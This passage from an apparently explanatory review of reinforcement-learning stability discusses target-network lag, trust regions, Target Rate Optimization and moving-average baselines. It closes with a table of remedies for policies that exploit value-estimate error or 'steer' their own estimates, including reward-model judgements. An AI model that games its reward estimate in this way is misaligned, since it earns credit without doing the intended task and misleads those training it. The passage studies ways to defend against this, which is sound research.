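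These results are good evidence that an enforced limit can prevent a collapse. The experiments didn't test the effect of lag, because they all used a target update rate of 0.005. Most also combined the trust region with pessimistic estimates from ten critics, so the trust region was not the only protection.

### Tuning the target's update rate

*Target Rate Optimization*, a workshop paper subtitled "Avoiding Iterative Error Exploitation", proposes adjusting the target network's update rate. Its abstract likens target updates to early stopping, a way to avoid overfitting, because each new target cuts short the fitting of the old one. Algorithms such as DQN keep updating the target even when this increases the training error, which makes the value estimates worse. The proposed algorithm therefore also optimises the training error with respect to the update rate.

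The abstract claims that this prevents divergence and increases returns in both discrete-action and continuous-action problems. It gives no scores, task names or number of runs, so the evidence is weak.

A target that never moves is the easiest to fit, so an algorithm that minimised only training error could, in principle, stop updating its target and make the lag permanent. In the one-state task from earlier, where the true value is 100, a target frozen at zero lets the estimate settle at 1 with no training error. Something else must therefore keep the target moving. The growing target-update periods described earlier avoid this problem because every period ends with a new copy of the current estimate.

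### Which remedies reduce lag?

The paired minimum, the policy delay and the noise on target actions all reduce errors that would exist even without lag. A trust region limits the harm from all kinds of error. To reduce the lag itself, a designer has to make the estimate more current or slow down whatever it tracks.

A moving-average baseline can track returns faster with little added variance. Raising τ from 0.005 to 0.05 cuts the total repeated credit from a given gap tenfold, from 200 to 20 in the earlier example. If successive returns are independent and equally noisy, a moving average has τ/(2 − τ) times the variance of a single return, so the faster average raises the variance of the return minus the baseline by only about 2%. Starting the average at the first observed return instead of zero also removes most of the gap at the beginning of training.

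Preventing steering requires a different approach. For example, an outer loop that selects among runs can compare them by their true return, as described earlier.

| Route | Remedy | What it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the error | Critic learns faster than the policy | Lag | Slower policy learning | Moderate: proofs for linear critics |
| Climbing the error | Growing target-update periods | Lag early in training, noise later | A schedule to tune | Moderate: tabular proof and small experiments |
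| Climbing the error | Training on transitions where online and target networks agree | Lag | About 3–18% more time, biased sampling | Moderate: better scores, but no measure of exploitation |
| Climbing the error | New judgements for the reward model | Outdated judgements | Labelling and retraining | Moderate: simulations with a model as judge |
| Climbing the error | Minimum of two critics | Error in general | A second critic, possible excess pessimism | Strong on some tasks, with harm on others |
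| Climbing the error | Delayed policy updates | Error in general | Fewer policy updates | Mixed: results differ by task and algorithm |
| Climbing the error | Noise on target actions | Narrow false peaks | Blurs real peaks too | Limited: one ablation on four tasks |
| Climbing the error | Trust region or fixed reference policy | Harm from any error | Blocks some useful changes, needs tuning | Strong for stability, untested for lag |
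| Climbing the error | Target Rate Optimization | Error from target updates | Unknown | Weak: an abstract without numbers |
| Repeated credit | Faster or better-initialised baseline | Lag | Slightly more noise | Limited: derivations |
| Repeated credit | Mean reward of the current group | Lag | Several responses per prompt | Strong: proof that the average gradient keeps its direction |
| Steering the estimate | Subtracting the average without clipping or unequal rates | Gain from cycles | Smaller differences between policies | Limited: derivation for continuing tasks |
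| Steering the estimate | Comparing runs by true return | Selection for steering | Separate evaluation runs | Limited: derivation |
| Steering the estimate | Swapping environments between learners | Selection for steering | Worse learning where environments differ | Weak: worked in small tests, failed in a news simulation |
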